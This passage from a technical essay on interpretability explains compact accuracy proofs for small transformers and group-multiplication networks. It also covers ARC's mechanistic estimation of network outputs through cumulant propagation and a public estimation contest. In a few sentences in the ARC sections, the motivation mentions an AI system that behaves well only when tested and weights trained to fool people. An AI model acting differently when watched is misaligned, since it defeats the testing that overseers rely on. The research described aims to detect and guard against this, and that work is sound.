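| Sub-cubic, simplified attention table, cheaper error bound | 2.1 million | 31.6% | 4,000 |

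The accuracies are averages over the 151 networks. Simplifying the attention table reduces the total computation only slightly, because Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the OV circuit. They still had to multiply out its matrices in full in every sub-cubic proof.

### Cost, tightness and faithfulness

Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies: brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants that combine different shortcuts. Proofs that required less computation generally gave looser bounds.

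They also scored each strategy by how much of the network it leaves unexplained (last column of the table). The score counts the numbers, or dimensions, that someone would still have to look up after accepting the explanation. Brute force treats the network as a list of 64 logits for each of 16.8 million inputs, about 1.1 billion numbers in all. Proofs that needed less compute tended to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. But the score is crude. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 dimensions unexplained in a network with only 8,320 weights, because the score counts the entries of a multiplied-out matrix as independent even when a few smaller matrices determine all of them.

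Among proofs of the same kind, a more accurate explanation gave a tighter bound, but across all the proofs, those that used the most understanding had the worst bounds. Gross and colleagues point out that this is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. A proof that uses more of the explanation also compresses the network more, and the compression loses some accuracy.

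The evidence for this comes from differences between the 151 networks. The simplified attention table describes some networks better than others, and the ratio between the two largest singular values measures how well it describes each one. The ratio averaged 620. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, networks with a ratio 100 higher had bounds about 2 percentage points tighter, and the ratio explained 41% of the variation in tightness. For longer lists, it explained between 22% and 42%. The relationship is real but moderate, and it covers only one kind of simplification in near-identical networks.

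The strategies also worked on longer lists. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks, with K = 5, 10 and 20 and one set with numbers up to 127. For K = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, or 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3. The cubic proof ran in under two minutes and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 88.4%. (At these lengths, the researchers could only estimate the true accuracy by sampling, which gave 99.5% for K = 20.) But these networks still have one layer and one head and use the same mechanism, so the results don't show how the computation needed for a proof grows as networks get more complicated.

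### Structureless error

Much of the lost accuracy comes from small errors that don't follow any pattern. Suppose the right answer scores 2 higher than the next-best answer, and a hundred small effects that the explanation doesn't cover each move that lead up or down by 0.05. If the directions are unrelated, most of the effects cancel and the total is rarely more than 1, so the network almost never makes a mistake. But a verifier that has only the size of each effect must allow for all hundred reducing the lead. Together they would subtract 5, turning a lead of 2 into a deficit of 3. If the same is true for every input, the guaranteed accuracy is zero.

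Adding up the hundred effects for each input would show that they cancel, but this requires running the network on every input again. A proof that uses less compute needs a short explanation of why they cancel, which may not exist if the errors have no structure.

Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with only four matrices. The attention table is the product of four smaller matrices, and they removed the strongest patterns from each, leaving remainders that looked like noise. In the network they studied most closely, the product of the four remainders changed the difference between any two scores in a row by less than 1.85. That is harmless because the scores of numbers that differ by 1 are about 7 apart, measured on the same scale (before the network divides the scores by √32). But multiplying the matrices is one of the steps to avoid in a proof that uses little compute, and the ways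 to limit the error with less compute gave very different answers.

| How the verifier limits the error | Largest possible difference |
| --- | --- |
| Multiply all four matrices and look | 1.85 |
| Multiply three, then bound the last step using differences within rows | 5.67 |
| Multiply together the largest singular value of each matrix | 43 |
| Bound every step using differences within rows | 97 |
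| Multiply together the overall size of each matrix | 2,732 |

The overall size in the last row is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The scores for 0 and 63 differ by only about 440, so with a possible error of 2,732, the verifier can't even rule out that the head gives 0 a higher score than 63.

An error of 97 equals about 14 steps, so the verifier can only certify lists in which the largest number is at least 14 above every different number. About 40% of lists meet that condition. When Gross and colleagues replaced the limit of 5.67 with 97 in otherwise similar proofs for this network, the guaranteed accuracy fell from 64% to 29%, although the network's true accuracy was unchanged.

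They suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why random errors don't build up from layer to layer. If so, better interpretability would not be enough to make worst-case proofs work for deep networks, where errors can compound over many more steps. This is only a suspicion, and the row-difference method shows that a better bound sometimes exists. But that method worked well only when three of the four matrices were multiplied out.

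They suggest reasoning about the typical case instead of the worst case. In the example with a hundred effects, treating the directions as independent gives the total a standard deviation of 0.5. A deficit would then require the total to deviate by more than four standard deviations, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000. This estimate is far more useful than a guarantee of zero, but it is not a guarantee, because training could have aligned some of the effects and the calculation would not detect it. ARC's work on estimating a network's average output uses this approach.

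### What an accuracy bound certifies

The bound of 95.3% means that the transformer, with one particular set of weights, gives the right answer on at least 95.3% of lists when each of the four numbers is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 63. Any other weights require a new run of the verifier, even if they come from training the same network a little longer. The written argument still applies as long as the design is the same.

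The proof certifies about 16 million lists and leaves about 790,000 uncertified. The average network gets only about 13,000 lists wrong, but the proof doesn't show which of the 790,000 they are. This is a serious gap for someone who needs to know about mistakes. A user whose lists often contain two large numbers close together might have mostly uncertified lists, and an adversary could deliberately use only uncertified ones.

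Gross and colleagues can partly answer this. Their verifier certifies groups of lists separately, so they can reweight the groups to get a bound for any other distribution over valid lists. If they don't know which lists the network will receive in use, they can choose a broad distribution. But the bound may be poor for a distribution far from the original one, because the verifier may not have concentrated its computation on the groups that matter for the new distribution.

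The framework works for any formally defined measure of performance, and Gross and colleagues explain how to adapt it to a standard training loss or to upper bounds. Such a definition is easy to write for "the largest of four numbers", but nobody has one for harmless advice. A bound on accuracy also doesn't show what goal a system has, since the bound would be the same for any goal that led to the same answers.

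The proofs themselves have a smaller gap. They use exact real-number arithmetic, whereas a computer rounds every result to a limited number of digits. A complete proof would have to show that rounding can't change the accuracy or the computed bound by more than a known amount. Gross and colleagues think existing methods could do this but leave it to future work. They also only sketch some of the arguments for the sub-cubic proofs.

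### Neurons, normalisation and larger models

This transformer lacks two components of large language models. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a block of ordinary neurons that usually follows each attention layer, and layer normalisation rescales the activations at each position to a standard average and spread. Both are nonlinear, so a verifier can't simply multiply their weights out in advance.

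*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies an MLP in a network that adds by the pizza method. It bounds the error of its explanation at 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the true error is 3% to 5%. Any bound below 100% is informative in this setting, but a tenfold gap in a single MLP is a bad sign for models with dozens of them.

People also write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies as the main obstacle to extending them to larger models. The paper suggests building proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that can describe several layers with one set of latents. A general procedure for doing this would work for any network that has a crosscoder. The paper does not give a formal proof, which would also have to bound the crosscoder's reconstruction errors.

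Other recent work handles larger models by proving narrower claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) takes a model the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and makes it easier to verify by removing normalisation after training and replacing some attention heads with short programs. It then verifies a three-connection circuit that closes quotation marks, using a fixed set of 1,280 prompts. Within that set, a solver can either confirm that a simple description matches the circuit exactly or find a counterexample. The result doesn't extend to other prompts or to the model as a whole.

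Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, keep layer normalisation and compute how the attention weights could change if a given input changed by up to a fixed amount. This can certify, for instance, that the positions receiving the most attention stay the same throughout that range. A researcher who has seen a head attend to a particular word can use such a certificate to show that the observation doesn't depend on that exact input. The certificate doesn't give the model's accuracy, even on inputs within the range.

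## Whether a shorter proof requires a human who understands

Gross and colleagues wrote their compact proofs only after working out how the transformer found the largest number. The proofs' compactness may have depended on that understanding, or only on regularities a program could have found and used just as well. Networks that multiply group elements offer a way to investigate this, because two teams explained the same kind of network differently and a third tried to turn the explanations into proofs.

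### The six symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle lies on a table with one corner at the top, one at the left and one at the right. Six moves leave it covering the same spot: doing nothing, turning it clockwise by 120° or 240°, and three flips, each of which keeps one corner in place and swaps the other two. Doing any two of these moves in a row has the same effect as doing one of the six, and every move has one that undoes it. A set of operations with these properties is a group. Mathematicians call combining two elements of a group multiplication, even when no numbers are involved.

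The order matters. Turning the triangle 120° clockwise and then applying the flip that keeps the top corner in place has the same effect as the flip that keeps the right corner in place. Doing the same flip before the turn has the same effect as the flip that keeps the left corner in place.

A network for this task receives two elements of a group and must output their product. The triangle's six symmetries give 36 possible input pairs. Addition on a clock face is also a group operation, but the order of the elements doesn't matter. The group researchers have studied most closely is S₅, which consists of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects and gives 14,400 input pairs.

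### Matrices or cosets

Each symmetry of the triangle corresponds to a 2 × 2 matrix that turns or flips the plane in the same way, and multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined move. Translating a group into matrices like this is called a representation. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023), the networks look up the matrices for the two inputs and multiply them. They then score each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the matrix that undoes the candidate and adding up the diagonal entries, which gives the trace. If the candidate is right, the matrices cancel and the trace is 2. If it is wrong, the result is either a turn, with trace −1, or a flip, with trace 0.

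The Fourier method for modular addition is a special case in which every matrix is a rotation. In a network trained on S₅, Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits. One uses 4 × 4 matrices, and the other records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. When they kept only the part of the logits explained by these two representations, the loss fell by 70%.

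In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) copied this setup and reached a different conclusion. Apart from the even-or-odd part, they found no sign that the neurons multiplied matrices. They noticed that each input to a neuron took only a few distinct values, and that the rearrangements sharing a value formed a coset. For the triangle, one way to form cosets is to sort the six moves into three pairs by where they send the top corner.

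Cosets are enough to work out a product. For example, a neuron might have to detect whether two moves together return the top corner to the top. The first move sends that corner to some place, and the second move fills the top from some place. The corner returns to the top only if the two places are the same. If the top is numbered 1, the left 0 and the right −1, the neuron subtracts the number of the first move's place from the number of the second move's place. A positive difference activates the neuron, which then lowers the logit of every answer that would put the top corner back on top. Negative differences get cut off, so other neurons have to cover the cases this one misses. There are nine pairings of a corner with a place, and 25 equivalent pairings in S₅.

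Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S₅. In 126 of them, removing the neurons that didn't fit any coset left the accuracy unchanged. The researchers explained the matrix-like pattern in the logits as a side effect of counting how many cosets a candidate shares with the true product.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite this disagreement as a reason to agree on criteria for explanations. Without them, researchers with two plausible accounts can only suspend judgement or choose by taste.

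### Using proofs to compare the explanations

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed. Three arrows can be drawn from the centre of the triangle to its corners, and each of the six matrices moves these arrows onto one another. Wu and colleagues call a set of arrows that behaves this way a ρ-set, after the usual symbol for a representation. In S₅, the simplest useful ρ-set has five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions.

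In their account, a neuron's inputs depend on where a matrix sends one of these arrows. These inputs are therefore combinations of matrix entries, as the matrix explanation requires. They are also equal for any two moves that send the arrow to the same corner, as the coset explanation requires. Wu and colleagues prove that any pattern with both properties must come from a ρ-set.

They also describe how the neurons work together. A triangle version of their circuit has one neuron for each pairing of a corner with a place. An active neuron subtracts its activation from the logits of the answers that match its pairing and adds half its activation to the logits of the others. With places numbered 1, 0 and −1, the right answer gets a logit of 2, two wrong answers get 0.5 and the other three get −1. These six values are the same for all 36 questions, but which answers get them varies.

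This makes a shorter proof possible. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, and runs it on a single question to find the right answer's lead over the others. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can be from the idealised ones, and certifies every question where the lead exceeds that bound. Wu and colleagues tried this verifier, and another based only on cosets, on 100 networks trained on S₅.

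| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Cosets alone | 0% | not reported |
| ρ-sets | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantees averaged 50.4% but varied widely. The ρ-set proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks and nothing for about half. Inspection showed that another 45 networks did not fit the account. In some, the numbers assigned to the places varied from neuron to neuron, and in others some pairings had no neuron. The average guarantee for the remaining 55 was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier teams described, and the mismatch was found because the proofs failed. The account fits less well for other groups. Among networks trained on the even rearrangements of five objects, 78% departed from it.

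The coset explanation could still be true despite its 0%. It doesn't say exactly what values a neuron should take, so the verifier has to assume harmful ones. Wu and colleagues concede that they may have been more pessimistic than necessary, since there is no formal procedure for turning an informal explanation into a proof. They also had no success with the matrix explanation, which leaves the neurons' multiplication step as a black box.

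Wu and colleagues also found that the earlier experiments were weaker evidence than they seemed. Stander and colleagues had tested the coset explanation by altering their networks, for example by replacing each neuron's cut-off with an absolute value, which lowered the loss. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to networks that add modulo 53. These networks can't use cosets, because 53 is prime, yet every change had an effect in the same direction as in the original experiments.

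### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The proof for group multiplication relies on a symmetry, and Yip and colleagues used an idea from calculus to shorten their proof about the pizza method. The pizza method needs its neurons to double an angle. Zhong and colleagues had run every input and confirmed that the neurons do this, but their check didn't explain how.

Yip and colleagues studied a network that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. Its neurons fall into groups, each with its own frequency w. Within a group, each neuron has an angle φ. The neuron's activation is proportional to max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)), and its effect on the logit for candidate answer c is proportional to cos(wc + 2φ), so the output angle is twice the input angle. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle.

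Adding up the neurons is therefore like estimating the area under a curve with thin rectangles. Each neuron contributes one rectangle, with its position given by φ and its width by the neuron's weights. With infinitely many neurons, the total would be an integral over the full circle:

∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. The curve has a maximum steepness that holds for all a, b and c, so the positions and widths of the rectangles are enough to bound the error. A verifier can compute that bound in one pass over the neurons, without running the network on any inputs.

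In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main input frequency matched its main output frequency. Those networks contained 358 frequency groups, of which 295 had a true error below 10%. The median guaranteed error for these 295 groups was 40%, compared with 85% for a naive bound. Much of the remaining gap between the guaranteed and true errors exists because errors in neighbouring rectangles partly cancel, and Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate that efficiently.

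Looking inside the neurons also showed that, despite the name "pizza", the network's logits fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula. The clock formula explains 98% of the variation, compared with 86% for the pizza formula. Most neurons carry a weaker second wave at twice their main frequency, which helps when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, where the pizza method is weakest.

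### From compression to understanding

One could argue from these results that short proofs need human insight. A brute-force proof checks the network's answer to each of the 14,400 questions about S₅ separately. A shorter proof has to cover many questions at once, which is valid only if the network handles them alike, up to an error that the verifier can bound. This would not work for a network that had stored 14,400 unrelated answers. Anyone with a shorter proof has therefore found a regularity, and finding regularities is a large part of what people mean by understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly describe good explanations as compressing observations by exploiting regularities. Yip and colleagues measure how well they have understood the MLP by the computation needed to check its behaviour.

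One objection is that a program could find the regularity, and in part one already has. Wu and colleagues used an automated procedure to assign each neuron its representation and its arrows, running it several times per network and keeping the assignment that gave the best bound. (The time in the table doesn't include this search.) Since a bad assignment only lowers the guarantee, a program can safely try any number of them. For this proof, people worked out what kind of assignment to look for and proved that one question was enough to check the idealised network, but that doesn't show that a program could never do the same work.

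A short proof can also be hard to understand. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. People could check the proof but found it hard to follow, and mathematicians later rewrote it in a more intelligible form. The original proof was valid before anyone had studied it, though perhaps any short proof becomes clear with enough study. The unreadable program that MIPS extracted for adding five numbers is a similar case.

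Other proofs are much shorter than brute force but still too long to read. For the transformer that finds the largest of 20 numbers, a proof that took a billion billion times less computation than brute force would still need about 2⁸⁸ operations. A person can still understand the strategy and leave the individual cases to a computer. Mathematicians treat the 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem roughly this way. It reduces infinitely many maps to fewer than 2,000 configurations, which a computer checked. This approach works because one strategy covers all the cases. A large network might need a great many strategies. Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that most interpretability methods don't try to explain many behaviours with the same building blocks.

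### Simplicity without a reader

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw their criteria for good explanations from the philosophy of science. Accuracy is the probability an explanation assigns to the observed data. They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that would generate it. In a compact proof, the tightness of the bound measures accuracy, and the amount of computation the proof requires measures simplicity.

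None of these measures requires an explanation that a person can follow. EQP's proof would score as well as a clear proof of the same length. Human knowledge can still affect the length in bits, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi measure it relative to a background theory. The ρ-set account takes a few lines for someone who knows representation theory and several pages for someone who doesn't. But the background theory could equally be a program's library of known patterns.

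Another of their criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that small changes to it cost accuracy or add complexity. The coset explanation does badly on this criterion because it allows many neuron values, including some that would make the network fail. The ρ-set account is much more specific. It also explains why networks learn one 4 × 4 matrix representation of S₅ far more often than another, which had been a puzzle. The more common one has a ρ-set of five arrows and needs at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten arrows and 100 neurons.

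### Structure, legibility and names

The argument that short proofs imply human insight combines three claims: compression requires structure, people can understand that structure, and structure people can understand has a familiar name.

Compression very likely requires structure, but some of that structure comes from the network's design rather than its training. For example, multiplying out weight matrices in advance saves time in any network with the same design, whatever it has learned. A shorter proof is evidence about what a network learned only if the proof relies on something an untrained network would lack, as the ρ-set proof does.

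The evidence that the structure is legible is much weaker. Wu and Yip and their colleagues found legible structure in many of their networks, but they chose tasks with well-understood mathematics, and people designed all the proofs. This work would therefore not have found proofs based on structure that people can't read, even if such proofs exist. The 45 networks that don't fit the ρ-set account could have such structure, since most of them answer almost every question correctly and nobody can yet say exactly how. They could also be ordinary cases that need more work. Wu and colleagues suspect that the ones with missing pairings approximate a sum in much the same way as Yip's rectangles.

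The cases differ in whether the researchers had a familiar name for what they found. Numerical integration is a standard topic in calculus, so Yip and colleagues could use its name as soon as they saw the pattern. Chughtai and colleagues knew of no earlier description of their matrix algorithm, and Wu and colleagues had to coin the term "ρ-set", although both groups could define their ideas with textbook mathematics. The verifier doesn't use the term, and only takes a list of matrices and vectors, which it checks against the weights.

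## Estimating a network's average output from its weights

The compact proofs lost much of their accuracy because the verifier had to assume that small unexplained errors were all in the same direction. ARC's estimation algorithms give up the guarantee of a proof and treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection.

### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, took this way of reasoning from mathematicians, who use it to guess at answers they can't prove. A standard example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but the number below a million is easy to estimate. About 1 in ln n of the numbers near n are prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. If n and n + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime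 with probability about 1/(ln n)². Summing this over all n up to a million gives roughly 6,250 pairs. The sum grows without limit as the cut-off rises, so the same argument predicts infinitely many pairs.

The real count below a million is 8,169. The guess is too low because n and n + 2 are related. When n is odd, so is n + 2, so both are odd half the time, compared with a quarter if they were independent. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. A third of the time, neither number is divisible by 3, compared with four ninths if they were independent. Correcting for every prime in this way multiplies the guess by about 1.32 and gives 8,250, within 1% of the real count.

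None of this is a proof, and a heuristic argument can be badly wrong. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* claims only that whenever such an argument fails, a more sophisticated one exists that explains the failure. Here, the more sophisticated argument is the one that corrects for 2, 3 and the other primes.

### What makes an estimate mechanistic

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it is deduced from the network's structure rather than inferred from a sample of its behaviour. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and a simple calculation from its weights suggests an average output of 0. Someone then runs the network on 100 inputs, and it returns 1 every time. The sampling estimate is now 1, but ARC argues that the mechanistic estimate should be 100/2ⁿ, because the results count only for the inputs that were run and the rest keep their presumed average of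 0. With 20-bit inputs, that is about 0.0001.

ARC is this strict because sampling relies on unseen behaviour resembling seen behaviour, and the two would differ in a system that behaved well only when tested. The rule seems perverse when a network really does always return 1, because the mechanistic estimate is then almost as wrong as it could be. ARC replies that there must be a short explanation for why such a network always returns 1, and that the estimator may return 1 once it has that explanation. The same rule applies inside the network. If two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator must not assume that they are correlated in general.

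"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offers "avoids random sampling" as a rough test but says that it isn't entirely correct. For example, an estimator may choose at random which inputs to examine, as long as it doesn't treat them as representative of the rest. It may also sample data from the outside world, since no one can deduce from a model's weights how often people ask for homework help. ARC justifies this second exception by noting that training has optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised the world in that way.

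### The matching sampling principle

A mechanistic estimator has to do at least as well as sampling. Averaging a network's outputs over N random inputs gives an expected squared error equal to the variance of the output divided by N. ARC writes N as 1/ε², so ε = 0.01 means 10,000 samples.

In its full form, the matching sampling principle is that every network design has a mechanistic estimator that does at least this well in about the same time, provided that it receives suitable advice about the network's structure. The advice can't be much longer than the list of weights. In symbols, θ stands for the weights, π for the advice and M(c, x) for the network's output, where c is a question and x a random input. For every θ there must be a π such that, for every ε, the estimator G runs in time proportional to 1/ε² runs of the network and satisfies

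E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x M(c, x)]

Here E_c is an average over random questions, and E_x is an average over random inputs. The left side is the estimator's squared error on a typical question, and the right side is the squared error that 1/ε² samples would achieve.

The principle includes the question c because without it, as in ARC's first version, the advice could be the average output itself, and G would only have to copy it. In a language model, c might be the topic of a conversation and x everything else about it. If c is 100 bits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions, too many for the advice to list the answers, so it has to describe something that helps with all of them. G only has to do well on average over c, because some values of c could encode an arbitrary program, which advice written before c was chosen can't describe.

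ARC's case for the principle starts from a circuit that takes 100 bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple calculation gives an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 samples are enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator needs a reason for the difference, and ARC considers two kinds. First, parts of the circuit might share inputs. For instance, treating the two brackets in (x₁ and x₂) and (x₂ and x₃) as independent gives an average of 1/16, but the right answer is 1/8 because x₂ appears in both. The estimator can be given this fact as advice. Second, the output might depend on only the first ten bits, and the circuit might happen to return 1 for 49% of their 1,024 combinations. No deeper reason exists in that case, but the advice can specify that only those ten bits matter, which lets the estimator run the circuit on all 1,024 combinations.

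The second case also shows why ARC hopes only to match sampling on networks in general. With time for 512 runs, the estimator can check half of the combinations and assume the rest average 0.5. Its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, modestly better than the 2.2 for 512 random samples. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks because they have more structure for an estimator to use.

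### Finding the advice

According to the principle, good advice exists, but it is useful only if someone can find it. In the "train and explain" version, a second algorithm has to produce the advice. It receives the same random seed as the training run, so it can follow every update to the weights. It must finish in about the time that training takes. ARC would consider doubling the computation used for training well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

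Following the training run may be necessary as well as convenient. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that an efficient observer could learn only its input-output behaviour from the code. If someone scrambled a network's weights in this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless.

The estimator doesn't have to check the advice, which is an important difference from compact proofs. Wrong advice can make an estimate too high or too low, whereas a wrong explanation in a compact proof can only lower the bound. ARC defends this choice with the example of a training procedure that tries many random networks and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. An explainer that recorded the search can report that the network is a fluke, but it has no short way to prove it. ARC thinks that having to verify such advice would increase the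 estimator's running time by a factor of the size of θ, which is impractical for a large model.

### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main estimation method works with cumulants, which are summary statistics of random quantities. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order cumulants are variances and covariances. A covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Third-order cumulants involve three quantities at a time, and so on. For a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), every cumulant from the third order up is zero, so these higher-order cumulants measure how a distribution differs from a Gaussian.

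Cumulant propagation starts from the cumulants of the inputs and updates them one layer at a time. In ARC's main test case, the inputs are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1. The update for each layer has two steps.

The matrix step, where the weights multiply the activations, is exact. If W is the matrix of weights, the list of means μ becomes Wμ and the table of covariances Σ becomes WΣWᵀ. Transforming a third-order cumulant takes three copies of W, and a cumulant of order k takes k copies.

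The algorithm approximates at the activation step, where each neuron applies its cut-off at zero (known as ReLU). In the second-order version, it treats each neuron's total as Gaussian and computes the mean and variance after the cut-off with a one-dimensional integral. For two different neurons, it multiplies their covariance by each neuron's probability of being active. Higher-order versions replace the cut-off with a series of polynomials (a Hermite expansion), because the cumulants of a polynomial can be computed from the cumulants of its inputs.

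The full list of cumulants is infinite, so the algorithm keeps them up to some order K and drops almost all of the rest. A layer of n neurons has about nᴷ cumulants of order K, so each extra order takes roughly n times as much computation. The algorithm's estimate of the network's average output is the mean it computes for the last layer.

The first neuron of the six-weight network, max(0, x − y), is small enough to do by hand. If x and y are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, then z = x − y is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2. Averaging over the positive half of the curve gives

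∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/4)/√(4π) dz = 1/√π ≈ 0.564

By symmetry, the average of the squared output is half of 2, or 1, so the variance is 1 − 1/π ≈ 0.682. The other neuron has the same mean, so the network's average output is 1.128. The calculation is exact, as it always is with one hidden layer.

Adding another layer introduces errors. Suppose h is the output of this neuron, h′ is the output of an identical neuron that takes two other inputs, and a neuron in the next layer computes max(0, h − h′). The difference h − h′ has mean 0 and variance 1.363. Treating it as Gaussian gives an average output of 0.466, but the true value is 0.399. The difference isn't Gaussian because it is zero whenever both neurons are off, which happens a quarter of the time. In a wide network, each neuron adds up hundreds of such terms with random weights. By the central limit theorem, the total is much closer to Gaussian,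 so the dropped cumulants matter much less.

### Random networks

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a full algorithm and analyses its error. An MLP here is a whole network built from layers of ordinary neurons. Each layer has n neurons, the weights are random Gaussian numbers with variance 2/n, and the inputs are also Gaussian. The algorithm estimates the average output of one particular network. The average across all random networks is zero, because the final weights are as likely to be negative as positive, so the algorithm has to estimate this network's deviation from zero.

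The first theorem says that for a fixed number of layers, the algorithm achieves a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε². Sampling takes time of the same order, since it needs about 1/ε² runs of the network and each run takes about n² operations. The second theorem shows that storing the largest table of cumulants in compressed form reduces the algorithm's time by a factor of the width n, to order n/ε². This theorem applies when the target squared error is of order 1/n² or smaller.

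Both theorems describe what happens as n grows, and they leave out constants that depend on the depth, so a network of width 256 won't necessarily get a 256-fold saving. The proofs also cover only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU. Wu and colleagues believe they could extend the proofs.

The analysis led to two corrections that the method needs in order to work. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's covariance with itself (its variance) does not. The algorithm therefore has to take extra care with cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, and for odd K it has to track one additional number from the next order up. When Wu and colleagues removed both corrections, the error stopped falling with width.

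They tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers, and used about 17 billion samples per network to get a reliable value for comparison. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithm beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. With two hidden layers, the factor was around 1,000. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads samples more evenly, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of 10 at most. The algorithm was also particularly good at estimating the probability of rare outputs.

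With eight hidden layers, the version with K = 4 did worse than sampling. The method's error grew roughly as the K-th power of the depth, while sampling's error doesn't depend on depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse.

These comparisons count arithmetic operations, and some of the counts assume efficient routines for symmetric tables that nobody has written yet. When the comparison used running time on a graphics processor instead, the algorithm still did better with two hidden layers, but its relative performance was generally worse. Results for two smoother activation functions, GELU and tanh, were similar to those for ReLU. For GELU and tanh, the researchers computed the one-dimensional integrals from 100 fixed points, a step they concede is arguably not mechanistic.

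### Training without samples

Because the estimate changes smoothly with the weights, it can replace sampled inputs in training. Wu and colleagues tried this with what they call mechanistic distillation, in which a small network (the student) is trained to copy a larger one (the teacher). The teacher was a random network of width 16 and the student had width 8, both with four hidden layers. They treated the two as a single network that receives every input twice. They used second-order cumulants to estimate the average squared difference between the outputs, and adjusted the student's weights to reduce this estimate without running the student on any inputs.

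The student trained with the mechanistic estimate learned to imitate the teacher, though slightly less efficiently than a student trained in the ordinary way with about the same computation per step. Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons. Their guarantees hold for random networks, and the student stops being random as soon as it starts to learn. The mechanistic estimate's errors are also systematic and can accumulate, whereas sampling errors differ from step to step and partly cancel.

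### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a public contest to improve on its algorithm. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC acknowledges that the existing methods break down as depth grows and says it expects significant improvements to be possible. AIcrowd, which runs the contest, gives each entry the weights of random ReLU networks and a fixed budget of operations, then scores the error of its estimates for the last layer. Entrants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

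The contest has changed the shape of the networks twice, most recently in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error of their method, cumulant propagation, relative to the variance of the output, is at most a constant times (depth/width)ᴷ. The depth/width ratio in the last column therefore largely determines how hard each round is for this method.

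| Networks | Width | Hidden layers | Depth/width |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main test of Wu and colleagues | 256 | 4 | 1/64 |
| Warm-up round | 256 | 8 | 1/32 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 1/8 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 |

For K = 3, the conjectured limit on the error is 512 times higher in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, and the published entries are consistent with this. *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes a Phase 1 entry that adapted the method of Wu and colleagues and, by the team's own account, did not score well. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a Phase 2 entry based on compressed third-order cumulants that stood around tenth on the public leaderboard and used about a quarter of the allowed computation.

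Two entries are little evidence of which methods work best, and the other write-ups don't settle the question. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, cites an entrant who scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than their own, nearly all of them undocumented. The prizes partly explain the lack of documentation, since most of the money is for good scores and only a smaller prize is for an explained idea. The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) guidelines for the smaller prize, *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants. Phase 2 closes on 17 October 2026, and a re-run on networks that no entrant has seen will decide the ranking. A win for a sampling method would be evidence against ARC's expectation, but it wouldn't show that no better mechanistic algorithm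 exists.

### Random products

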